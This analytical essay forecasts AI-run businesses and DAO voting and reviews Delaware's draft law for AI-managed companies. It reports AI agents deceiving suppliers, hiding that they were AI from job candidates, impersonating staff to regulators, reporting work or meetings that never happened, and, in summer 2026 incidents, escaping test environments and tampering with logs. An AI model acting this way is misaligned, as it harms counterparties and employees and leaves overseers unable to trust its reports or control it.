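In September Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four such games without colluding. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because models that colluded in a quarter of all games would still avoid it in all four about 32% of the time. All three also deceived their suppliers. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A higher balance can therefore reflect better management, more cheating or both.

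### A shop and a café with human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It had signed a three-year lease and given an AI agent, Luna, a corporate credit card, a $100,000 limit and the goal of making a profit. SFist (2026) reports that Luna was built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent chose the products and prices, dealt with vendors, and advertised for, interviewed and hired the staff. People greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

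Andon Market's website carries a post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, replying to a reader who had asked for logs of human and AI decisions. According to the post, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. This is the business's own account of the agent's independence. It also shows that the agent can turn to humans for help, which makes Andon Market closer to a company with AI management under a human board than to one without any human control.

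Luna had the shop ready for its opening day but forgot to schedule any staff. It also ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). More seriously, daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own report, says that Luna did not tell some job candidates it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them. Luna forecast a profit within three months, but KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought this unlikely.

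Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, with a Gemini-based agent called Mona as manager and human baristas. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026), quoting Andon Labs, adds that the baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

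A forecaster could easily misread the café's early takings. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700, in the first two weeks. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports sales of more than $5,700 since the opening, but also that less than $5,000 of the original budget was left and that the café seemed to be struggling to make a profit. Sales also depended partly on novelty, which an ordinary café with an AI manager could not count on. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports 50 to 80 curious customers a day, including an AI researcher who had come to see the experiment.

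Mona's mistakes also affected its staff. One barista said that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. His salary was good, but Andon Labs said it would have stepped in if Mona had set a bad one. Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. This was a worse failure than the eggs because those employees might have to answer for what it wrote. Company law determines who is liable for such acts.

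### HurumoAI and Skyfall AI

At HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed almost entirely with AI agents, agents reported work that nobody had done. Claudius had similarly recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. In a vending business, anyone can check an agent's claims against the stock in the fridge and the bank balance, but much office work produces little besides a report. An owner who relies only on agents' reports could believe for weeks that a product was being tested when it wasn't.

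Skyfall AI plans to buy a small firm and double its revenue in six months. This would be a better test in one respect, because an existing firm has past accounts to compare with, which Andon Market and the café lack. Revenue is a poor target, though, since Claudius could have doubled its revenue by selling twice as many metal cubes below cost. The plan alone should not change anybody's forecast. A convincing trial would also publish profit, cash and the number of times people stepped in, and even then it would cover only one firm, chosen by the buyer.

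### How an AI voter works

An AI could take part in governing a DAO by voting, without managing anything. Researchers find DAOs attractive for this because their proposals and votes are public and few members vote. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) notes that turnout often falls well below 10% of eligible members. *QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) cites participation as low as 20–30% of token holders on critical votes, and adds that in many DAOs fewer than ten holders have more than half the voting power.

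The AI voter that Capponi and colleagues built starts from a link to a proposal. One tool fetches the text, the options and the voting record. Another collects the forum discussion and measures how favourable it is. A third tracks how the vote develops over time, and a fourth measures changes in the token's price and in the money held in the DAO's programs within three days of a proposal. The system gives all this to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, with instructions to pick the option that will maximise the organisation's long-term growth and to explain the choice.

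Researchers had an AI model vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Lido. Its choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, while the average human voter sided with the result 76.6% of the time. To check whether the model was copying whichever side was ahead, the researchers withheld the discussion and the running tally. The match rate fell only to 91.7%.

But most of the votes were easy to predict. The median winning option had 99% of the voting power. On the 156 contested proposals, where the winner had 60% or less, the AI matched the result only 54.2% of the time. On the contested proposals with two main options, it matched 58.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

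Jansen and Verdot's system has the AI rate each option from 0 to 100 on several fixed criteria, each with a weight. The option with the highest total wins:

score of an option = Σ (weight of criterion × rating on that criterion)

Suppose a DAO gives benefit a weight of 60 and safety a weight of 40. The AI rates "yes" 80 on benefit and 40 on safety, and rates "no" 40 on benefit and 90 on safety. "Yes" wins with a weighted total of 6,400 to 6,000. If the weights were swapped, "no" would win by 7,000 to 5,600 with the same ratings, so whoever sets the weights may have more power than the AI.

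Jansen and Verdot imagine three stages. In the first, people do the rating. In the second, AI agents representing different stakeholders do it, but people still make the final decision. In the third, the agents decide alone. They used three OpenAI models to test the ratings on 102 decisions that PowerDAO took between December 2023 and September 2025.

| Model | Both yes | AI yes, DAO no | AI no, DAO yes | Both no | Agreement |
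|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-mini | 56 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 8 | 38 | 24 | 54.9% |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 3 | 46 | 29 | 52.0% |

The DAO approved 70 of the 102 proposals, so a program that always answered "yes" would have agreed with it 68.6% of the time, more often than any of the models. The newer models look worse on this measure mainly because they answer "no" more often. All three models score between 0.16 and 0.19 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance given how often each voter answers "yes" (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

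Jansen and Verdot argue that the stricter models may still be preferable, since approving a bad proposal can do more harm than rejecting a good one. They give a model 10 penalty points for each proposal that only the model approved and 1 for each that only the DAO approved. GPT-5 does best, with 76 points against 214 for GPT-4-mini. But a program that rejected everything would score 70, better than all three models. Neither measure shows that an AI that reads the proposals does better than a program that always gives the same answer.

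### Why agreement does not make a vote good

Both studies score an AI's answer as correct when it matches the DAO's past decision, even though that decision may have been a bad one. In Capponi and colleagues' data, a quarter of the proposals drew ten voters or fewer, and a few large holders can settle a vote in their own interest. An AI that recognised a bad decision and voted against it would therefore score lower than one that repeated it.

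Capponi and colleagues tried to address this by looking at how the token price moved after each decision. In most categories the price rose after 46–52% of the decisions the AI supported and after 46–48% of those the DAO adopted. They take this as a sign that the AI's choices make economic sense. The comparison can't show that, because the AI and the DAO chose the same option more than 90% of the time, so the two percentages mostly describe the same events. Where they disagreed, the market was responding to the DAO's choice, and nobody knows how it would have responded to the AI's. The AI also did clearly worse in one small category, the 71 proposals that offered several options and did not call for a change to the protocol, where the price rose after 32% of its choices and 47% of the DAO's.

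A better test would use decisions whose results people can check later. A DAO that funds software projects could have an AI predict, before the vote, which projects will deliver on time. Members would then compare its record with their own. Nobody normally finds out what rejected projects would have delivered, but the DAO could fund a few of them at random to learn.

### Personal voting agents

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed giving each DAO member a personal AI agent that votes on their behalf. The systems above instead produce one recommendation for the whole organisation. A personal agent is easier to judge because its owner can read a sample of proposals, decide how to vote and check whether the agent chose the same. Nobody has to agree on which vote was best for the DAO.

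Personal agents would address low turnout, because members would no longer need to read every proposal. Jansen and Verdot cite a simulation in which AI recommendations raised turnout by around 40%. But higher turnout does not help small holders much when votes are weighted by tokens. If nine people hold 51% of the tokens and vote together, they win even if everybody else's agent votes against them. And if most members' agents used the same model, one misleading proposal could fool thousands of them at once, much as Claudius and Seymour both fell for the onion contract.

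DAOs are at an early stage of using AI delegates. Capponi and colleagues say that several communities are experimenting with them and point to proposals for personalised voting agents at Arbitrum, one of the DAOs they studied. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 118 papers on AI agents and blockchains and found only isolated works on AI participation in governance. They also say that current methods cannot formally verify that a language model with billions of parameters follows its specification, as they can for a simple rule-based program. A member who hands over a vote would therefore have to trust the agent or check its votes afterwards.

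### From small trials to large firms

Routine commercial mistakes seem to diminish as models and tools improve. Claudius sold less at a loss once it could see what its stock had cost, and newer models earn more than older ones in the same simulated year. A forecaster can reasonably expect further progress in ordering, pricing and answering honest customers.

AI agents still often made mistakes about their physical surroundings and staff in spring 2026, but Luna and Mona ran on models older than GPT-6 Astra, and the latest models may do better. Greater capability might just make agents better at deception, though. Luna hid from job candidates that it was an AI, Mona wrote in other people's names, and the models that Andon Labs tested in September cheated suppliers while running their businesses competently. Forecasts of when AI could run a company should therefore give separate probabilities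 for whether it can make a profit and whether it can do so within the law.

The trials were also harder than normal business in some ways and easier in others. Anthropic's employees and the Journal's reporters tried much harder to trick the agent than most shoppers would. But Andon Labs found the premises, supplied the money and stood ready to intervene, and the publicity brought in customers.

Publicity makes a profit weaker evidence that AI can run a shop, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that current models can run an ordinary small shop at a profit. If they can, Andon Market has a 60% chance of making a profit in its first year, and if they can't, it has a 20% chance. A profit would then raise the forecaster's estimate from 30% to 56%, and a loss would lower it to 18%. But if curious visitors give even a badly run shop a 40% chance of making a profit,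 a profit would raise the estimate only to 39%. A profit at Andon Market should therefore change a forecast somewhat, but less than a later profit at a second shop without the publicity.

An AI-run shop is weak evidence about a large firm, partly because a large firm makes many more decisions. If an agent makes 30 decisions a day and one in a thousand is seriously wrong, the owner faces a serious mistake about once a month. A firm that makes 30,000 decisions a day at the same error rate makes about 30 serious mistakes a day. Large firms employ people and systems to catch errors, but if a firm replaces them with more copies of the same model, the copies may miss the same errors.

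The DAO studies are even weaker evidence, because a voter picks from options that somebody else has written and can be right most of the time by approving nearly everything. An AI voter with a 92.5% match rate has not been tested on whether it can notice that a supplier is about to fail, think of an alternative and get people to carry it out, as a manager must.

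## How company law and regulators respond

Every agent in these trials worked for a company that people owned and could shut down. Company law determines whether AI-run companies must have human owners who can shut them down, and who pays when an AI manager does damage. Forecasters therefore need to know what the law already permits, what changes legislators might propose and how often such proposals become law.

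### What existing law already allows

Shawn Bayern proposes creating a company without owners by having an LLC's last member withdraw and leave a program in control. The method relies on the freedom that LLC statutes give to private agreements. The model statute that many states have copied dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can replace. If he is right, the company continues under the program's control. The software needs no legal rights of its own, because the company is the legal person.

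The legal scholar Matthew Scherer replied in 2018 that the statutes do not allow this. Under Delaware's LLC Act, a company that loses its last member dissolves unless it admits a new one within 90 days, or within another period that its agreement sets. A founder could set that period at 200 years, but a judge could refuse to enforce the clause. Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's reading in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) but worried that a company with nobody to imprison would appeal more to criminals than to legitimate businesses. The need for a registered agent, a person or firm in the LLC's home state who accepts legal papers, is also a practical obstacle because that agent can resign.

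An owner who stays avoids most of these doubts. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) repeats Nay's 2023 claim in *Science* that several states have no clear legal bar to a company run by AI with no human above it. On that view, the owner of the online shop could hand its management to software today. The owner would not normally owe the company's debts, but would still be liable for personal carelessness, such as giving the company's credit card to an agent known to cheat suppliers. The dispute in Delaware is largely about this remaining liability.

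Wyoming passed a law for DAOs in 2021, and Tennessee followed in 2022. Both laws treat a registered DAO as a kind of LLC and require its name to show that status. As passed, both let founders choose between management by members and management by smart contract. Wyoming allows smart-contract management only if the contracts can be updated, which makes it harder to build a company that nobody can change. A Wyoming DAO also dissolves if it does nothing for a year.

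The drafters were thinking of fixed programs. An AI model normally runs on ordinary servers, so a DAO that wanted an AI manager would need a smart contract that carries out whatever the model approves. A court might then have to decide whether the contract or the model manages the company.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and inanimate objects.

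These bans on AI personhood prevent an AI from owning property or suing in its own name without a company. They do not stop it from running a company, because the company is the legal person. Utah's legislature passed a DAO statute only a year before its personhood ban, and the two do not conflict.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go much further by barring AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of any company. Only a law like this would affect the online shop. Someone forecasting how many states will "ban AI companies" could count three already, or none, depending on whether a personhood ban qualifies.

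### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp to solve two identification problems. The first, which they call thin identity, is connecting each act of an AI to a human. The second, thick identity, is telling AI agents apart, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did wrong rather than on a copy of it.

The A-corp would provide thin identity directly, since every certificate is linked to an identifiable owner. Thick identity is supposed to emerge from incentives. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals, and under this scheme A-corps hold both. An AI manager that shares its certificate with an agent that has other goals risks losing those resources, so it has a reason to vet agents first. A-corps that choose badly would run out of money, so the survivors should be companies with coherent goals, which avoid fines for the same reason ordinary firms do.

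The argument assumes a manager that protects its company's assets. Claudius, the agent that ran a shop in Anthropic's office, kept giving discounts to people who asked for them, and the threat of a fine probably would not have changed that. Bankruptcy would eventually remove such a company, but its customers and creditors would bear the losses first. Arbel and colleagues also think voluntary adoption would be insufficient, and discuss legal mandates. Mandates would be needed because an operator who wants to avoid blame would leave the agent outside any A-corp. A mandate would be a much bigger change than Delaware's draft, which only offers a new legal form to those who apply for it.

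### Delaware's draft bill

The draft is behind schedule. A 2025 resolution directed Delaware's AI Commission to prepare a framework for testing AI agents, and DeRobertis reported that the legislature would have draft legislation by January 2026. In December 2025 the commission was still turning ideas into a draft (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). The text is dated 2 June 2026, and Spotlight Delaware reported on it that month. Nay, whose company Norm Ai builds legal software, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, presented it to a national audience on 14 July, so some accounts date the plan to June and others to July. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's review published on 30 November, the draft awaits the legislature's return in January 2027.

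**Ownership.** An AIC dissolves if it loses its only member, so Bayern's route would not work. If it loses its AI manager, the member must run it and appoint a new agent within 30 days. In the sandbox, the applicant becomes the member and must be a Delaware entity. The Delaware General Assembly's draft excludes individuals from its definition of an entity, although press accounts say the member can be a person or a company. Under the draft, the online shop's owner would have to put an ordinary company between themselves and the AIC.

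An AIC may test its business only with counterparties, and the same definition applies to them. On a literal reading, an AIC could sell chargers to other firms but not to households. This may be a drafting error, because the draft also requires AICs to tell counterparties how to make consumer protection complaints. If the wording stays, the shop would not qualify.

**Capital.** An AIC must be able to continue as a going concern, pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business. It must also pass two numerical tests, where M is a minimum that the Secretary of State sets:

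total assets > total liabilities + M

cash and equivalents ≥ M

The draft gives no figure for M. Suppose it is $50,000, and an AIC has assets of $120,000, including $60,000 in cash, and owes $65,000. It passes, because its assets exceed the $115,000 total of M and its debts. If a customer's claim then adds $10,000 to the AIC's contingent liabilities, the AIC needs more than $125,000 in assets, and its owner must put in a little over $5,000.

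The owner's duty to keep adding capital as necessary, which a creditor can enforce, could undo the limited liability that the bill provides. If a court orders the AIC to pay $2 million that it doesn't have, the creditor could argue that the owner must supply the missing money. The owner would point to another clause, under which the AIC's debts are its own. Legislators may well amend this part. If they don't, how much the creditor can recover still depends on the owner's assets, and the owner may itself be a company with few assets. However, the draft requires applicants to prove that they are adequately capitalised.

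**Liability.** The owner of an adequately capitalised AIC is not liable for its acts merely because the AIC was the owner's instrument or agent. The AIC must be adequately capitalised at the time of the act, not when the victim sues. The owner loses this protection if they used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or allowed business that they should have known was outside its stated purpose. A violation counts as wilful even if the person did not know that the law prohibited the conduct but should have known.

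Courts often need to know what a defendant knew and intended, which is difficult to establish when the defendant is managed by software. The draft presumes that an AIC knows whatever its agent has stored or could derive from its training, and that the agent intended both its acts and their foreseeable consequences. Mona, the AI manager of the Stockholm café, wrote to regulators in the names of the café's employees. Under these presumptions, an AIC in the café's position could not easily have called the emails a malfunction. Fasken doubts that anybody can predict how the presumptions would work in practice.

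**Records.** Under Delaware's plan, an AI agent running a company must document every action in a signed record. The owner can read the whole record and the Secretary of State can demand to see it, but the public has no access because documents the state collects under the plan are exempt from disclosure. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes transparency as the big question about the plan. Fasken is also concerned that an agent might tamper with the evidence officials use to judge it, since AI agents manipulated records and audit logs in recent incidents.

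**Admission.** A committee with ten voting members would choose the participants. The Secretary of State would chair it and appoint two others, and the governor would appoint four, so together they would fill seven seats. The Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission would hold the rest. Applicants could ask for exemptions from state rules, though the agency that enforces a rule could refuse. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply. Nobody could appeal the committee's decision to admit or reject an applicant. Banking is the only business the draft forbids, and members of the drafting subcommittee hope to attract financial technology, education and healthcare firms.

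**Time limits.** The scheme starts within six months of enactment and runs for 30 months. Each test can last up to 24 months, and the Act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. Legislators may have to decide on an extension without a full record, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say the timetable gives them one. If the scheme takes the full six months to start, it ends on the day the Act expires, and the committee's final report is due up to six months later. Legislators would then have to rely on interim reports, which the committee may publish but doesn't have to.

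### The dispute over the bill

Supporters argue that AI agents will do business regardless of what legislators do. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want to give each agent a legal identity so that victims have someone to sue and money to claim. They warn that the activity will otherwise move offshore. WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* quotes Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, as saying that Delaware would be "irresponsible to ignore this". More companies and LLCs register there than in any other US state.

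The corporate law professor Christopher Bruner sees no overall plan for dealing with harm caused by such companies, and notes that officials have not explained whom they would admit. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania calls the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worries about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. But TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* quotes Andrew Baker of Berkeley, who predicts "an overly generous liability shield" without a well-developed justification.

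Whether Baker is right depends on what the AIC adds to an ordinary LLC. An LLC already protects its owner from the company's debts. The AIC would also protect the owner from claims that the AI was the owner's agent or instrument, and in return it would impose a capital test, a log and official supervision. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive for joining. If so, the scheme would appeal most to owners who fear being sued for what their AI agents do. In Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), state representative Frank Burns similarly predicts that the shield will encourage people to use riskier models.

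Hoffman's objection is easier to test because applications can be counted. If owners can already let AI run an ordinary LLC with less paperwork, few will apply.

Fasken points out that managers behave well partly because they fear losing their jobs, reputations or freedom. An AI manager has none of these to lose, and more capital would not change that. The only deterrent left is the loss of money, which is limited to the amount in the company. The firm asks whether the state should also require insurance or a guarantee from the parent company, either of which would help victims more than a log would.

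On 26 October James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House oversight committee, wrote to Delaware Governor Matt Meyer with concerns that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency* reports that he also feared regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use state rules to lock out competitors. He asked for documents going back to January 2025, including officials' chats with AI systems, and gave the state until 9 November. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) warns that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives.

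Meyer dismissed the letter as electioneering. But the state had earlier refused to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. Delaware Public Media then found a $10,000 consulting payment from September. The sum is small, but the state's refusal to discuss it strengthened Comer's complaint about secrecy.

The election changed the threat but did not remove it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses, so Comer will lose his chair in January. But incoming Democratic chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, and Burns, a Democrat, shares Comer's worry about liability.

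### A bill's path as a chain of probabilities

The bill becomes law only if several things happen in order. A legislator has to introduce it, a committee has to release it, both chambers have to pass it and the governor has to sign it. The probability of the whole is

P(law) = P(introduced) × P(released | introduced) × P(House passes | released) × P(Senate passes | House passes) × P(signed | Senate passes)

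where the bar means "given that". Because the bill creates a tax, Delaware's constitution requires three-fifths of each chamber, or 25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators.

People often go wrong by estimating each step separately and then multiplying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five steps looks 80% likely. Multiplying gives a 33% chance of passage. But suppose each step depends on whether the legislature's leaders back the bill, which is 50% likely. If they do, each step has a 98% chance, and if they don't, 62%. Each step still averages 80%, but the chance of passage is now 50%, because a bill that clears the first step probably has the leaders' support, which makes the later steps more likely.

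Delaware offers several reference classes, and none fits well. The 2025 resolution that began the project passed easily, but it only asked officials to draft a framework and did not commit anyone to adopting it. BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025) records 40 votes for the resolution in the House and 21 in the Senate, five days after its first recorded action.

State AI bills in general seem to pass at a much lower rate. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026) cites 150 AI laws passed across the states in 2025 and more than 1,500 bills under consideration in 2026. That gives a rate of about 10%, but the figures come from different years. Most of those bills also lack the support of a Secretary of State who helped to design them and a governor who, like this bill's, replied "On it!" to a call for AI-run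 companies.

Delaware's company-law bills usually pass, sometimes very fast. Senate Bill 21 of 2025, which made it harder for shareholders to sue controlling owners, took about five weeks from introduction to signature despite loud opposition. Such bills are the closest procedural comparison for the AIC bill, because the law firm that drafted it has long helped write them, but they are a poor match in substance. Legislators passed Senate Bill 21 in response to companies that were threatening to leave, while no group of companies is known to be demanding the AIC. State senator Stephanie Hansen also told WHYY that the summer's incidents with AI agents gave her "a lot of pause", a concern legislators don't usually express about amendments to company law.

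A forecaster also has to decide whether the question is about the bill becoming law, the first AIC being formed, or the AIC lasting as a legal form. If Meyer signed the bill on 30 June 2027, the scheme might not open until the end of December, and the committee would normally have 30 days to decide on each application. The bill could therefore easily be law by December 2027 without any AIC existing yet. The Act would then expire in June 2030, so the AIC would need a second vote to survive to 2033.

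Congress could interrupt the chain by overriding state law. Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) describes a draft House proposal, the Great American AI Act, that would allow the federal government to override state AI laws for three years. States could not regulate how companies develop models but could still regulate how people use them. A law about who may manage a company looks more like a regulation of use, so the proposal is probably a smaller risk to the AIC than it first appears. Burns fears more broadly that Congress might take over company law altogether.

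### How a legal form spreads between states

If Delaware passes the bill, other states may copy it, as they copied the LLC. Wyoming created the LLC in 1977 and Florida followed in 1982, but no other state did before 1988. Owners wanted limited liability without a corporation's extra layer of tax, but they couldn't be sure the Internal Revenue Service would allow it. In 1988 the IRS ruled that it would tax a Wyoming LLC as a partnership. Colorado and Kansas passed LLC laws in 1990, four more states did in 1991, and ten did in 1992, including Delaware. By 1997 all fifty states had one.

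DAO laws have spread more slowly. After Wyoming in 2021 came Tennessee in 2022, Utah in 2023 and New Hampshire in 2024. (Vermont had passed a law on blockchain-based LLCs in 2018, and starting the count there gives a lower rate.)

These dates give an annual hazard, the chance that a state without the law adopts it in a given year. If the hazard h stayed constant, the expected number of followers among the other 49 states after ten years would be

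49 × (1 − (1 − h)¹⁰)

| Period | Annual hazard per state | Expected followers after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| LLC, 1977 to 1988 | 0.2% | 1 |
| DAO laws, 2021 to 2024 | 2.1% | 9 |
| LLC, 1988 to 1992 | 9% | 30 |

The range from 1 to 30 is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but it shows what kind of event to watch for. In 1988 an outside authority removed the main doubt about the LLC, though the LLC itself hardly changed. The equivalent for the AIC might be an insurer willing to cover AI managers at a normal price, or a court in another state that respects the owner's limited liability. Without such an event, the first two rows are the better guide.

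The LLC is also a poor comparison because thousands of small businesses wanted what it offered, and it was permanent from the start. Delaware's AIC would be a three-year trial, so a cautious legislature elsewhere could wait for the results. It might never need to copy the law, since an owner in Ohio can form a Delaware company. The owner's home state could still refuse to let an AI-managed company do business there.

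DAO laws are closer in subject, but the number of states that have passed them doesn't show how many DAOs register. Personhood bans spread about as fast over the same years, with three states adopting them between 2022 and 2024. A forecaster who cites the DAO laws as evidence that states are becoming more open to software-run companies should also count the bans as evidence against it.

### Rules made after something goes wrong

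Some laws follow a disaster rather than a trend. Enron, an energy trader that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001, and the United States passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts by the end of July 2002. The Dodd–Frank Act came 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. People remember the scandals that led to laws, so these examples can exaggerate how reliably a big scandal produces one within two years. In 2017, the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a breach affecting about 147 million people, and Congress responded by making credit freezes free but did not pass a general data protection law.

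The government response to the AI incidents of summer 2026 is still developing. AI companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments, hidden mistakes and broken into other organisations' systems. On 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar led 18 members of Congress in demanding immediate hearings (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). In September the White House and six companies agreed on internal monitoring and outside audits. The agreement is voluntary, and no comprehensive federal framework exists (CBS News, *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*). In November the state governors proposed that the federal government oversee national and international risks while states keep their authority to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National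 AI Framework*).

Despite all this activity, there is still no federal statute after about five months. Sarbanes–Oxley took eight months, so it is too early to call this a failure to act. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, and a new Congress arrives in January.

Illinois enacted a law on the most advanced AI models in July 2026, the same month that agents attacked Hugging Face, but legislators must have begun work on the bill well before the attack. Forecasters who count every law that follows an incident as a response to it will overestimate how often incidents cause laws.

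The incidents are also less relevant to AI-run organisations because the agents belonged to large AI laboratories and were mostly taking part in tests. The rules under discussion concern those laboratories. The Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and defines catastrophic risk partly as death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A café whose AI manager cheats its suppliers would fall far below these thresholds. An event that ruined many customers or creditors and left them with nobody to sue would probably matter most for AI-run organisations.

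Even then, the direction of the response is uncertain. Hansen took the summer's incidents as a reason to hesitate over the AIC, while Meyer saw AI agents as a reason to proceed, because the sandbox would bring them under some human control. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, objected that the agents had escaped from technical sandboxes (sealed computing environments), whereas Delaware is proposing a supervised legal scheme. That distinction is correct, but supervisors would still depend on technical controls to stop an agent and on its logs to find out what it did.

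A rough model keeps these uncertainties apart. Let h be the annual chance of a serious incident involving an AI-run company, and q the chance that a given legislature responds by restricting such companies. The chance of a restriction within n years is

1 − (1 − hq)ⁿ

With invented values of 20% for h, 30% for q and seven years, the answer is 35%. If the law takes two years to pass, only incidents in the first five years count, and the answer falls to 27%.

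The weak point is h, because it depends on how many AI-run companies exist. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of causing serious harm. A sandbox with 12 of these companies running for two years would have a 79% chance of no serious incident, and its supporters could fairly report a clean record. Ten thousand companies with the same risk would cause about a hundred serious incidents a year.

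## Rival jurisdictions and geopolitical fragmentation

A company can cause harm in a country where it isn't registered. Its owner can register it online in one country while its customers, staff and servers are elsewhere. Forecasts of where AI-run organisations will form, and who will control them, therefore depend on how governments react to one another's laws.

European company law shows how regulatory competition between countries usually unfolds. England let people form a company with almost no capital, while Denmark and Germany required a substantial sum. In *Centros* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of an English company just because its Danish owners had formed it to avoid the Danish minimum. Tens of thousands of German businesses then became English companies. In 2008 Germany responded by creating a company form that needs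 only one euro of capital.

A country can also stop recognising a foreign company's legal form. After Britain left the EU, an appeal court in Munich held in 2021 that an English limited company run from Germany was no longer a limited company there. German law would treat it as a partnership, or as a sole proprietorship if it had one owner. Its owners could therefore become personally liable for its debts even if they had changed nothing.

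### Which country's law applies

In the United States and many other countries, the law of the place of registration governs a company's internal affairs, such as who manages it and what the manager owes the owner. The law of the place where the company operates mostly governs harm to strangers, employment, consumer protection, tax on local sales and licences to trade. If the online shop were a Delaware company selling chargers in France, Delaware law would determine whether software could manage it, while French and EU law would determine whether it could sell the chargers and who would pay if one caught fire.

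The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill on AI-managed companies broadly follows this division. Delaware law would govern an AIC's internal affairs and its owner's liability for its debts. It would also govern contracts that don't specify another law, and civil wrongs unless the usual choice-of-law rules select another law, as they often do when the injury happens outside Delaware. Customers who had received the required disclosures would have to bring disputes about a tested transaction to Delaware's Court of Chancery. If a fire destroyed a customer's kitchen and a neighbour's flat, the neighbour would not have agreed to anything and could try to sue in their home courts.

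Registering a DAO with one regulator gives it little protection from others. American CryptoFed DAO became Wyoming's first registered DAO in July 2021. That November, the federal Securities and Exchange Commission halted the registration of its two tokens.

The owner's limited liability is the most uncertain part, because it depends on whether other jurisdictions recognise the company. Many US states apply the home state's law to the owners of an out-of-state LLC, and do not let officials refuse to register the LLC just because its home law differs. But these statutes often cover only entities classed as LLCs under their home law, and the Delaware draft uses a different name for its form. A court in another state might still respect the AIC's liability shield, but the owner could not be sure beforehand.

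Recognition abroad would vary by country. For companies formed outside the EU, Germany normally looks to the place where people actually run the company, which is how the English companies lost their status. A 1954 treaty obliges Germany and the United States to recognise each other's companies, so an American AIC would have a better claim in Germany than a company from the Marshall Islands. A German court could still object on grounds of public policy. It would also be hard to say where software runs a company from, since there are several possible places, such as the location of the server, the owner's home and the office of the firm that supplies the model.

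### What Delaware could gain or lose

Delaware gets a large share of its budget from company registrations, though the exact share depends on which fees and which budget people count. Bouthier (2026), in *Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy*, puts it at more than a third of the state's operating budget. WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer touts incorporation growth, but hasn’t released tax revenue data* reports revenue of $2.1 billion, about 26% of the $7.97 billion budget limit for fiscal 2028 given in Delaware Public Media's *Money and Politics in Delaware* (2026). Although the number of registered entities rose from 2.1 million to 2.2 million in 2025, the state's forecasters expected no growth in this revenue in fiscal 2027 or 2028.

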